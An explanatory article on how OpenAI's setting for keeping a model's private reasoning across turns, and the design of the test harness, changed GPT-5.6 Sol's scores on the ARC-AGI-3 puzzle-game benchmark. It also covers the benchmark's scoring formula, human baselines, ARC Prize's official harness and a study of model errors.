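# Retained reasoning and GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3

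## Reasoning models, turns and the ARC-AGI-3 games

OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it played through the benchmark's official test program. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI used a program that kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old history instead of deleting it. OpenAI reported both scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, a post of July 29, 2026.

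ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 to test how efficiently an AI system learns something new compared with a person. The best commercial model at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-6 Astra a best score of 62.7% with the minimal official program and 99.9% with a program that preserves its reasoning. The games are no longer hard for the strongest models, but the same model still scores differently under the two programs. This gap is related to what information the model still has available when it chooses its next move.

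### Reasoning tokens and the context window

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before its visible reply, a reasoning model also writes private text, made up of reasoning tokens, in which it breaks down the problem and tries out approaches. Developers who use an OpenAI model through its API, the interface that lets their programs send it requests, cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the range across the industry is wider. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that on one puzzle from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

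In a game, the model's visible reply may be only the name of a button. The reasoning before it can include a guess about what the button does, a reason for choosing it over the others, and a plan for the next ten moves. This reasoning may not be available at the next move, because a model carries nothing over by itself.

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text request as "independent and stateless". The model's parameters don't change between requests, and the model receives only what the new request contains. A program therefore has to resend the earlier messages for a conversation to continue. In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the model can respond properly to "Orange." only if the request also includes the earlier "knock knock" and the model's own reply, "Who's there?"

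A model's context is everything it is given in a request. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, counting input, visible output and reasoning. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the limit is 128,000 tokens. Reasoning takes up this space even though nobody outside OpenAI can read it, and OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to leave at least 25,000 tokens free for reasoning and replies. A long history therefore leaves less room for further reasoning. Once the history no longer fits, a program has to shorten it, either by deleting the oldest part or by replacing that part with a summary.

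So a model retains only what somebody puts back into its context. This applies to its private reasoning as much as to the visible messages. Someone reading the transcript can easily see that a message is missing, but can't see that reasoning is missing, because the transcript never showed it.

### Turns and harnesses

A turn is one user message and everything the model does until the next user message. If a user asks a model to fix a bug, for example, the model may read files, run tests and edit code for an hour before it reports back, all in one turn. Each of those steps is a tool call, which is a request by the model for an outside program to do something and return the result. The model can reason between tool calls.

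In a game test, the length of a turn depends on how the tester builds the test. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an alternative test program for ARC-AGI-3, says that in the official program each request to the model yields at most one game action, and the program sends the history again with the next request. Each move is then a separate turn, so a game of 500 moves has 500 turns. A tester could instead let the model make many moves through tool calls within a single turn. This choice affects the model's memory because OpenAI's API treats reasoning from the active turn differently from reasoning from earlier turns, and a setting determines whether the model gets the earlier reasoning back.

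A language model can only output text, so a program called the harness connects it to the game. The harness turns the current picture from the game into text or an image, adds whatever it keeps of the past, and sends everything to the model. It then reads the chosen action from the reply, passes it to the game, collects the new picture and repeats the process. The important choice here is what to keep of the past. ARC Prize's official harness sent back the model's earlier visible replies without the reasoning behind them, while OpenAI's harness sent back both.

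A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. People tend to attribute it to the model alone, which does little harm as long as the harness provides everything the model needs.

### What a game looks like

The earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks were static. A solver got a few pairs of colored grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied the rule to a new grid. One request contained all the evidence for a puzzle, so a model could do all its reasoning at once and lost nothing if that reasoning was then discarded. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets evidence one move at a time and has to explore to find most of it.

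The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, which ARC Prize calls a frame. Nothing happens until the player acts, but one action can set off a short animation and return several frames. ARC Prize lists four actions that roughly correspond to up, down, left and right, a fifth whose meaning depends on the game (it might rotate something or pick it up), a click on any one cell, an undo and a reset. Each game offers some of these. Its replies list the available actions, but not what they do or which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

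They do not include the rules or the goal either. The designers also left out numbers, letters, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely on little beyond what the paper calls core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some things pursue their own aims.

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games aren't told the rules and have to work them out. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and also cataloged each game's rules. In BP35 (the games have only short code names, to avoid giving anything away), the left button moves the player's piece one cell left if that cell is clear, and a solid block stops it. If gravity points upwards and the cell above is clear, the piece rises. Clicking a green support removes it.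 These rules are easy to understand once explained, but there are many of them. The catalog lists 320 rules that players need to finish the 25 public games, or about 13 per game. Players also make wrong guesses. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tested the idea, and dropped it.

Each game has at least six levels by design, and *Schema* (2026), another paper on playing these games with language models, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is a tutorial without words. ARC Prize made it easy on purpose and accepts that random button-pressing sometimes completes it. The developers tested later levels with a million random steps to make sure that luck alone would not complete them. These levels are difficult because each tends to add something new to the rules of earlier levels and require the player to use all of it at once.

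The games are also deterministic. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), whose experiments include ARC-AGI-3, gives its AI players a description stating that the same moves from the same start always produce the same result. A rule that a player has correctly worked out on level 1 is therefore still useful on level 5, and a player who has lost it has to use more moves or reasoning to work it out again.

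ARC Prize says the games are meant to test four abilities. Exploration means getting information by acting. When new purple objects appeared in the game LF52, one player whom Liu and colleagues recorded had no idea what they were, clicked on them, and tried to make a green object jump across them. Modeling means turning such observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is necessary because players aren't told what counts as winning. A player of TU93, a kind of maze with guards in it, decided that the green endpoint must be the goal and headed for it before anything had confirmed this. Planning and execution means finding a route to the goal and correcting it on the way. A player of LP85 planned to place an orange object first and a yellow one second, but found that moving the yellow one also moved the orange one, and so had to revise both the plan and their idea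 of the rules.

ARC-AGI-3 games are long relative to a model's context window. *VISTA* lists human baselines for the public games that range from 171 to 1,843 actions, with an average of about 685. It puts one frame, written as text, at roughly 4,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window would therefore hold fewer than 50 frames, even before counting the model's reasoning. No harness that uses text grids can show a model the whole of an average game at once, so each needs some policy for what to leave out.

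ARC Prize divides its 135 games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | open demonstration; anyone can play or test on them |
| Semi-private | 55 | hidden; official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | hidden; the ARC Prize competition |

The public games are easier than the hidden ones, which contain many rules that the public games do not. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can tune a system to the public games. OpenAI's 13.3% and 38.3% are both public-set scores, so they aren't comparable with leaderboard scores. OpenAI could still use them to compare two harnesses with the same model on the same games, because anything the model may have learned about those games in training was available in both runs.

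### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which rewards an agent (the AI player) for finishing levels and for using few actions to do so. An action is anything the agent submits that affects the game, including a reset. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game aren't counted, so the agent can think for as long as it likes before each action without lowering its score. Retained reasoning can therefore raise RHAE only by reducing the number of actions or by helping the agent finish levels it otherwise wouldn't have.

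For each finished level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline $h$ by the agent's number of actions $a$ and squares the result, up to a maximum:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In official runs, however, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a finished level scores at least 4%.

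The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132%. The text is correct. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current statement of the rules, sets the maximum level score at 1.15, and *VISTA*, which reports results from the official scoring software, gives the formula in the form shown earlier. ARC Prize also recorded in that software's April 2026 release notes that the level cap rose from 100% to 115%.

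An agent reaches this maximum with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Strong agents do so regularly. In one full run in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the agent earned the full 115% on 62% of the levels it finished.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, so the tutorial counts for little and the last level for most. A second limit applies here. For a game with $n$ levels of which the agent finishes the first $k$,

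$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term is the finished levels' share of the total weight. It prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the ones it finished. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of $E$ over all games.

In a hypothetical game with five levels, the human baseline is 20 actions per level. Real games have more levels, but ARC Prize's illustrations also use five, and it keeps the sums short. The agent completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions and fails the fourth.

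| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15 = 15%. The limit for three finished levels is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, but the agent was too slow to come near it.

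If the agent in the example had matched the human baseline on all three levels, it would have scored exactly 40%. If it had finished all five levels but taken 40 actions on each, it would have scored only 25%, even though it would have won the game. An agent could therefore score 38.3% by finishing every level of every game with about 1.6 times the human number of actions, or by matching the human baseline for a little over half of each game and then getting stuck. The score is not the percentage of levels finished, and only the game records show how the model earned it.

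Level scores can exceed 100% so that efficient play on some levels can make up for a slow one. In the example, an agent that takes 18 actions on each of the first four levels earns 115% on each, so it can take 23 on the last and still score 100% for the game. Under the old cap of 100% per level, that slow level would have lowered its game score however well it had played the rest. ARC Prize had seen this happen to good players.

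RHAE counts actions that help a player learn the rules the same as actions that use them. In Liu and colleagues' recordings of human players, which are all of games the player won, 9.1% of actions served only to gather information and another 28.4% served both to gather information and to make progress.

### The people behind the baseline

The human baseline comes from tests that ARC Prize held several times a week at a center in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published six days earlier, reports 458 participants.) The participants were members of the general public, and ARC Prize did not select them for puzzle skill. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Supervisors prompted players to wrap up a game after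 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

Each person got one attempt at a game they had never seen before. They could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them independently finished every level.

For each level, ARC Prize then ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took, and uses the upper median as the baseline. With either four or five finishers, that is the third. When there are two middle players, the baseline is therefore the one who took more actions, which favors the agent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that this rule replaced the previous baseline, the second-best player, on April 14, 2026. In at least one level, players could make an early wrong choice, with no way of knowing it was wrong, that put the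 lowest action count out of reach. A single lucky player could therefore set a baseline that careful players would not meet. ARC Prize estimated that this change and the higher level cap together added about half a percentage point to scores.

The ranking leaves out everyone who did not finish the level, often most of the players. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games total 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it. Only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did, so under the upper-median rule the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of the group, since somebody solved each one, but not of the typical participant.

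A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would get on a first try. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but it fits the completion counts and is a more useful comparison than 100%. Measured against it, GPT-5.6 Sol went from a little over a quarter of the average tester's score to about four fifths, with no change to the model.

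ARC Prize gave people and models the same information: a short instruction to win the game, a list of available actions, and no hint that this was an AI benchmark. The human participants had no scratch pad or code to help them, but at move 200 they could still use whatever they remembered working out at move 20. Whether a model still had what it had worked out earlier depended on the harness.

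## The official test program and its results, March to July 2026

Between March and July 2026, ARC Prize tested commercial models on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal program that it later named the Standard harness. The best official score rose from 0.5% to 30.2% in that time.

### One move in the official harness

On each move, the harness sends the model the current frame as a grid of characters, along with earlier messages. The model reasons privately and replies, and the harness searches the reply for an action. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, a guide for developers, the reply can be ordinary text containing the name of an available action, or structured data containing exactly one action. A click also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63.

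For the next move, the harness adds the reply and the new frame to the history but leaves out the private reasoning. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that the model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes next to them, but not to the plans and insights that led to those moves.

*ARC-AGI-3* prints in full the five-sentence instruction given at the start of each game. The instruction tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for the exact action, and explains that the harness will execute the last action named in the reply. Its last sentence is "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

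That last sentence lets a model keep notes. It can write a rule or a plan, end with the action, and find both in its context on the next move. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this in the game LP85, where it had to set pieces aside until it needed them. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes the model's explanation that two tracks were independent, its plan to "park the lower color-11 tile one step right", and the click that followed. If the model had replied with only the click, the next request would have included the tile's new position but not the reason for the move.

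However, the instruction doesn't mention that the private reasoning will be gone. A model has to infer that anything it leaves out of the reply is lost, and then decide what to copy before it's clear what will matter later. A player who has just discovered what one button does may not write down that two others did nothing.

In practice, some models wrote no notes. ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread of June 1, that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, did not think out loud in their replies and returned only an action, such as "ACTION1". ARC Prize then rewrote the instruction to explicitly invite the model to include context it wanted to carry forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that this would cost $40,000. Those six were presumably the four models tested at launch plus GPT-5.5 and Claude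 Opus 4.7.

The early GPT and Gemini scores therefore come from runs in which the model had its own past button presses, the resulting frames, and little else. It could look at the frames again and redo its reasoning, but it had to do so on every move.

Later models made much better use of notes. GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September 2026, invented a shorthand for them. One note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click for each of three operations. Such a note takes up little space and saves the model from having to find the controls again.

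### How much of a game the model could see

The harness also limited how much of the visible history the model received. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI, the harness deleted the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, the number of frames that fit is

$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 42.7$$

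so the model could see at most 42 complete frames. The real number was lower, because replies also take up space and a single action can return several frames of animation. If a model writes 1,000 characters of notes per move, only 34 moves fit.

The games are much longer than 42 frames. The table compares that figure with the human baselines for the public games and with the most actions ARC Prize allowed in an average game, which was five times the baseline.

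| Game | Actions | Share covered by 42 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest human baseline | 171 | 25% |
| Average human baseline | 685 | 6% |
| Longest human baseline | 1,843 | 2% |
| Average game, at five times the baseline | 3,425 | 1% |

Many single levels don't fit either. The average baseline across the 183 public levels works out to about 94 actions, more than twice as many as the model could see. An agent that used its full allowance on such a level would take about 470 actions, and by the end it would no longer be able to see the first nine tenths of them.

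Truncation also deleted the model's notes, because they were part of its replies. A rule written down on move 10 was gone by about move 52 at the latest, unless the model had written it down again. To keep a note for a whole game, the model had to copy it repeatedly, but the instruction did not mention truncation.

A model that had lost its reasoning but could still see the old frames was able to work out a rule again by thinking longer. Once the frames were gone too, it had to repeat the experiment, and the extra actions lowered its score.

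ARC Prize knew before launch that memory would be a problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes context management as a central challenge of the benchmark and says that a simple rolling window of frames quickly uses up a model's context. Two outside teams that worked on the benchmark before its release built harnesses to get around this. ARC Prize chose not to use such harnesses for its official scores.

### Why ARC Prize kept the harness minimal

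ARC Prize wanted its official scores to measure how well a model handles a task that nobody prepared it for. To show how easily a harness can undermine this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

Less extreme harnesses have the same problem to a smaller degree. A developer who has played a few of the games knows that they have levels, that rules carry over from one level to the next, and that it helps to track objects and test one button at a time. The developer can put this into the harness as instructions, or choose tools that suit such games. This raises the score, but part of the gain comes from the developer's knowledge, and the model is no better at anything else. ARC Prize also had some evidence for this. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised one model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but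 left it at 0% on another.

Deciding what to remember can also be part of the task. The designer of a memory system for ARC-AGI-3 has to choose whether to keep old frames, a list of rules, or a map of places the player has visited, and each choice builds in an assumption about what matters in these games. ARC Prize later explained that the official harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game and makes the model responsible for what it keeps in its notes. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can learn anything a person can, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

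The other main reason was to make scores comparable. AI companies offer different features for storing reasoning, shortening histories and running code. If ARC Prize used each company's own features, a gap between two scores could come from the features instead of the models. It therefore gave every model the same instruction and no tools. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy.

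ARC Prize also expected useful, general harness features to move behind the companies' APIs eventually, where they would benefit official scores even with a minimal harness. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. Outside researchers used the technique first, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

These are good reasons to exclude game-specific help, but weaker reasons to discard a model's own reasoning, because its thoughts on the previous move contain no advice from a developer. Human players kept their earlier thoughts, so the procedure differed in this respect between people and models. ARC Prize could correctly point out that the model was free to write anything in its reply, but a person doesn't have to decide after every move which thoughts to keep. People later disputed whether the harness also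 treated the AI companies equally.

### The official scores

The table lists the main models' official scores up to late July 2026, all from the semi-private games. Most of the July figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores.

| Date | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
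| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| June 1, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July 16, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.32% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |

A model that scores below 1% has achieved almost nothing. In a six-level game, finishing the tutorial level at the human baseline earns about 4.8% of the game's score, which adds less than 0.09 percentage points to the total across 55 games. The best score at launch was equivalent to about six tutorial levels finished at that baseline.

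Differences between such scores mean little. In launch week, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gave GPT-5.4 0.26% and Opus 4.6 0.25%. The April version of ARC Prize's paper put them in the opposite order. ARC Prize's changes to its scoring rules in between could only raise scores, so they don't explain why GPT-5.4's fell. ARC Prize also runs each test only once.

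GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, 18 times GPT-5.5's score, and was the first frontier model to win a whole game in ARC Prize's testing. Alberto reported that the full test at the highest reasoning effort (the setting for how long a model reasons) cost close to $20,000. Testing Opus 4.8 had cost a little over $10,000, ARC Prize's stated limit at the time.

Part of the jump from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may have come from the new instruction. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5 with the old instruction, under which GPT models returned bare actions, and said in June that it would use the new one from then on. Nobody has published a run of GPT-5.5 with the new instruction, so the size of this effect is unknown. The change is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because Grok 4.5 scored only 0.32% a week after Sol.

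Claude Opus 5 then scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model won five public games that no model had won before. The foundation had little time for the test and ran it only at high reasoning effort, the lower of the two settings it used for Opus 5 on the older ARC-AGI benchmarks.

Opus 5's result shows that a model could make considerable progress with the official harness. A model that reasons well about the frames it sees and writes good notes can partly make up for the reasoning the harness discards. The result doesn't show how much losing that reasoning lowered any of these models' scores, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many other ways.

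The models tended to do better on the public games. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% there against 1.5% on the semi-private set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% against 7.8%. (ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set. That contradicts its own paper and these results, although it may be true for newer models.)

### The study of 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of the two models to find out why they did so badly. A replay is a recording of a game that shows each action next to the model's reasoning for it.

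ARC Prize downloaded the logs of both models' runs on the public games and wrote a correct strategy for each game. It then used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to compare the model's reasoning with the correct strategy and identify where the reasoning went wrong. The agents looked for patterns across one model's games and then across both models, and a person checked the findings. The study found three common errors.

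The most frequent failure was to identify an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, the player uses a container and paint to reproduce a target picture shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one button rotated the container, and by step 6, that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0% on the game.

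A second error was mistaking the game for a familiar one. The models explained what they saw in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many other games. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It used up its actions on tests that would have made sense in Breakout, and also scored 0%.

Models also finished levels without understanding how they had done it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 developed its mistake into a new theory, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

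ARC Prize concluded that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 was good at discovering what individual actions did, but it quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but did not commit to it. In ar25, where two objects move as mirror images of each other, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

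The study has some weaknesses as evidence about what caused these errors. It doesn't report how often each error occurred. Because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, ARC Prize used separate runs in an "analysis mode" that prompted the model to describe its thinking more explicitly. The model may have behaved differently in those runs, which did not count towards its official score.

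ARC Prize's accounts of individual games don't always agree either. According to the replay study, Opus 4.7 recognized the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4 and cleared the first level with a correct understanding of it. But in the June thread, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions of probing to clear that level and never put the rule into words. The model's score of 0.15% on the game fits the June account, because finishing the first of the seven levels at the human baseline would have earned about 3.6%. ARC Prize may have been describing two different runs, or the model may have noticed the mirroring early but failed to use it.

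### Which errors could lost reasoning explain?

The replay study attributes the errors to the models and doesn't consider whether the harness contributed to them. Any contribution from the harness is easy to overlook in a replay, because an analyst at step 60 can scroll back to what the model concluded at step 23, and the reasoning looks continuous. Of its earlier reasoning, the model could see only what it had written in its replies, and only as far back as truncation allowed.

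In cn04, for example, Opus 4.7 found the correct way to interact with the game at step 23, which was to rotate a shape and then place it. By step 60 it was pursuing progress that did not exist. The window held at most 42 frames, so the oldest frame visible at step 60 was from step 19 or later. With 1,000 characters of notes per move, the oldest would have been from step 27, and the model could no longer have seen the frame from its discovery. It may have abandoned the right idea because it no longer had the evidence for it.

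Opus 4.8 had similar trouble later in dc22. It won the first three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five contradictory theories and repeating the same clicks. That was more than eleven times as many actions as the window could hold, so by the time the model tried its fifth theory, it could no longer see the moves that had counted against the first and might well have returned to that theory.

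Lost reasoning could also be why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered. A model that must reinterpret the game on every move will not always reach the same interpretation. Without a record of why it preferred mirroring to Tetris, it has no particular reason to stay with mirroring.

This suggests a different explanation for the contrast ARC Prize drew between the two models. Claude models wrote their thoughts into their replies, and GPT models generally did not. Opus 4.7 could therefore reread its theory on the next move, which would help it stick to that theory, right or wrong, while GPT-5.5 had to start over. The analysis mode complicates this explanation, because GPT-5.5 wrote more in those runs and some of that text may have carried forward. ARC Prize did not test the explanation, but it fits the foundation's observations about as well as a difference in the models'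 ability to form theories does.

Other errors have little to do with memory. When Opus 4.7 failed to combine rotating and dipping in cd82, the two observations were at most a few moves apart, and both were still visible because truncation had not deleted anything yet. The model had lost its reasoning from step 4, but it could have worked out the effect of the rotation again from the frames. It more likely failed because it didn't consider what the two actions were for.

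The wrong theory in ka59 is an even clearer case. The whole first level took 37 actions, few enough to fit in the window if the model's notes were short. Opus 4.7 misread the click while the evidence was available, and the error carried over to the next level. Keeping more of the model's reasoning would also have preserved the mistake, and might have made it harder to abandon.

Mistaking a game for Breakout also comes from the model's training. People make the same kind of mistake, as the BP35 player did with the Mario pipe. Memory helps a player drop such an idea, since a player who forgets that a test failed may return to the idea ten moves later.

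GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize tested after the study, made fewer errors of the kind that memory can't fix. In the analysis that Alberto quotes, ARC Prize found that Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and lost later, in planning and execution. As games required longer chains of inference, Sol could not combine what it had learned into a working plan. A plan of many moves is also hard to carry out when the reasoning behind it disappears after the first move. Before OpenAI published its rerun, Alberto guessed that reaching 50% would depend less on a smarter model than on scaffolding, the program around the model.

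## The API setting that keeps reasoning across turns

ARC Prize's harness left out a model's earlier reasoning, and until GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI's own API also removed it whenever a new turn began. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, said that a conversation's input and visible output carry over from one step to the next "while reasoning tokens are discarded."

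OpenAI made an exception for tool calls because a model does better if it can continue its earlier reasoning once it has the result. OpenAI therefore told developers to send back all the reasoning since the last user message, along with the tool calls and their results. When the user sent another message, the model lost that reasoning too.

*Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a worked example in which OpenAI warned that the model would not see reasoning from an older turn even if a developer included it in the request. jumploops, a commenter on Hacker News, noticed the effect in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The free share of the context window jumped after each user message, for instance from 70% to 85%. An analysis of the requests showed that the reasoning from past turns, which had filled that space, was gone.

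OpenAI gave little justification for discarding earlier reasoning. Its explanation, in the documentation that jumploops quotes, is that the model "does not reuse reasoning items from previous turns", which describes the practice more than it explains it. Saving space is an advantage, and the model loses little in an ordinary chat because its visible answer usually contains the result of its thinking. It loses much more in a game where the visible reply may be the name of a button.

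### Responses API and Chat Completions

OpenAI offers developers two main interfaces. The older one, Chat Completions, takes a list of messages and returns the model's next message. The newer one, the Responses API, returns a list of items, such as reasoning, messages and tool calls, in the order the model produced them. A reasoning item contains the model's private reasoning in a form that the developer can't read but can send back with a later request.

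Coffey and Mital (2025), who work at OpenAI, explain in *Why we built the Responses API* that Chat Completions drops the model's reasoning between calls, while the Responses API preserves it. They compare the model under Chat Completions to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room. They report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test of agents that use tools to help customers, when it used the Responses API, and they attribute the whole difference to preserved reasoning. They also report 40–80% better use of the cache, which lowers cost and delay by letting OpenAI reuse earlier processing.

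OpenAI reported these figures itself, and the post does not make clear whether the 5% gain is relative or in percentage points. The figures date from September 2025, when models did not yet get reasoning back from earlier turns. Coffey and Mital write that thoughts survive "into the next turn", but they seem to mean the next request. The gain on TAUBench must then have come from reasoning kept between tool calls. That gain is far smaller than the one OpenAI later reported on ARC-AGI-3.

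### The three values of `reasoning.context`

OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists persisted reasoning, the company's name for retained reasoning, among GPT-5.6's new features and recommends it for better quality over several turns. Developers control it with the `reasoning.context` parameter, which has three possible values.

| Value | Earlier reasoning the model receives |
|---|---|
| `current_turn` | only reasoning since the last user message |
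| `all_turns` | reasoning from earlier turns as well, if the request has access to it |
| `auto` | whichever of the two is the model's default |

Omitting the parameter has the same effect as setting it to `auto`. GPT-5.6 models default to `all_turns` and earlier models to `current_turn`, so the same program can behave differently when the model changes. Each response includes the mode that was used.

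It is less clear which older models accept `all_turns`. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models lists the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6.1 Sol, but a developer who tried it reported in the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted the value and GPT-5.2 returned an error.

An older model that accepts the value may not benefit as much. *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) says OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 from end to end with persisted reasoning and compaction (the summarizing of long histories) so that the model would not have to reconstruct earlier context. A model trained with its old reasoning in view has presumably learned to use it, but GPT-5.4 may not have learned to do so.

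### Three moves under each value

Suppose that on move 1 of a game, a model reasons that the small blue square is probably the player. It decides to press the first button as a test and to head for a gap on the right if the square moves. Its visible reply is "ACTION1", and the square moves.

The table shows what is in the model's context when it starts reasoning about each of the first three moves. F is a frame, R is a stretch of private reasoning, and A is a visible reply or tool call. The table omits the opening instruction because it is always in the context.

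| Move | Each frame is a new user message, `current_turn` | Each frame is a new user message, `all_turns` | Each frame is a tool result, `current_turn` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | F1 | F1 |
| 2 | F1, A1, F2 | F1, R1, A1, F2 | F1, R1, A1, F2 |
| 3 | F1, A1, F2, A2, F3 | F1, R1, A1, F2, R2, A2, F3 | F1, R1, A1, F2, R2, A2, F3 |

The `auto` setting works like `all_turns` for GPT-5.6 and like `current_turn` for GPT-5.5. The table assumes that the harness makes all earlier items available.

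If each frame is a new user message and the value is `current_turn`, the model starts every move without its reasoning from earlier moves. On move 2, its input shows that it pressed a button and that the blue square is now somewhere else. It can work out again that the button moves the square, but its plan to head for the gap is missing, so it has to look over the whole frame and make a new plan, R2, which is gone by move 3.

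With `all_turns`, the model still has R1 in its context on move 2, so it can compare the new frame with its earlier prediction and continue toward the gap. By move 100, it can use its reasoning from up to 99 earlier moves, as long as that reasoning still fits in the context window.

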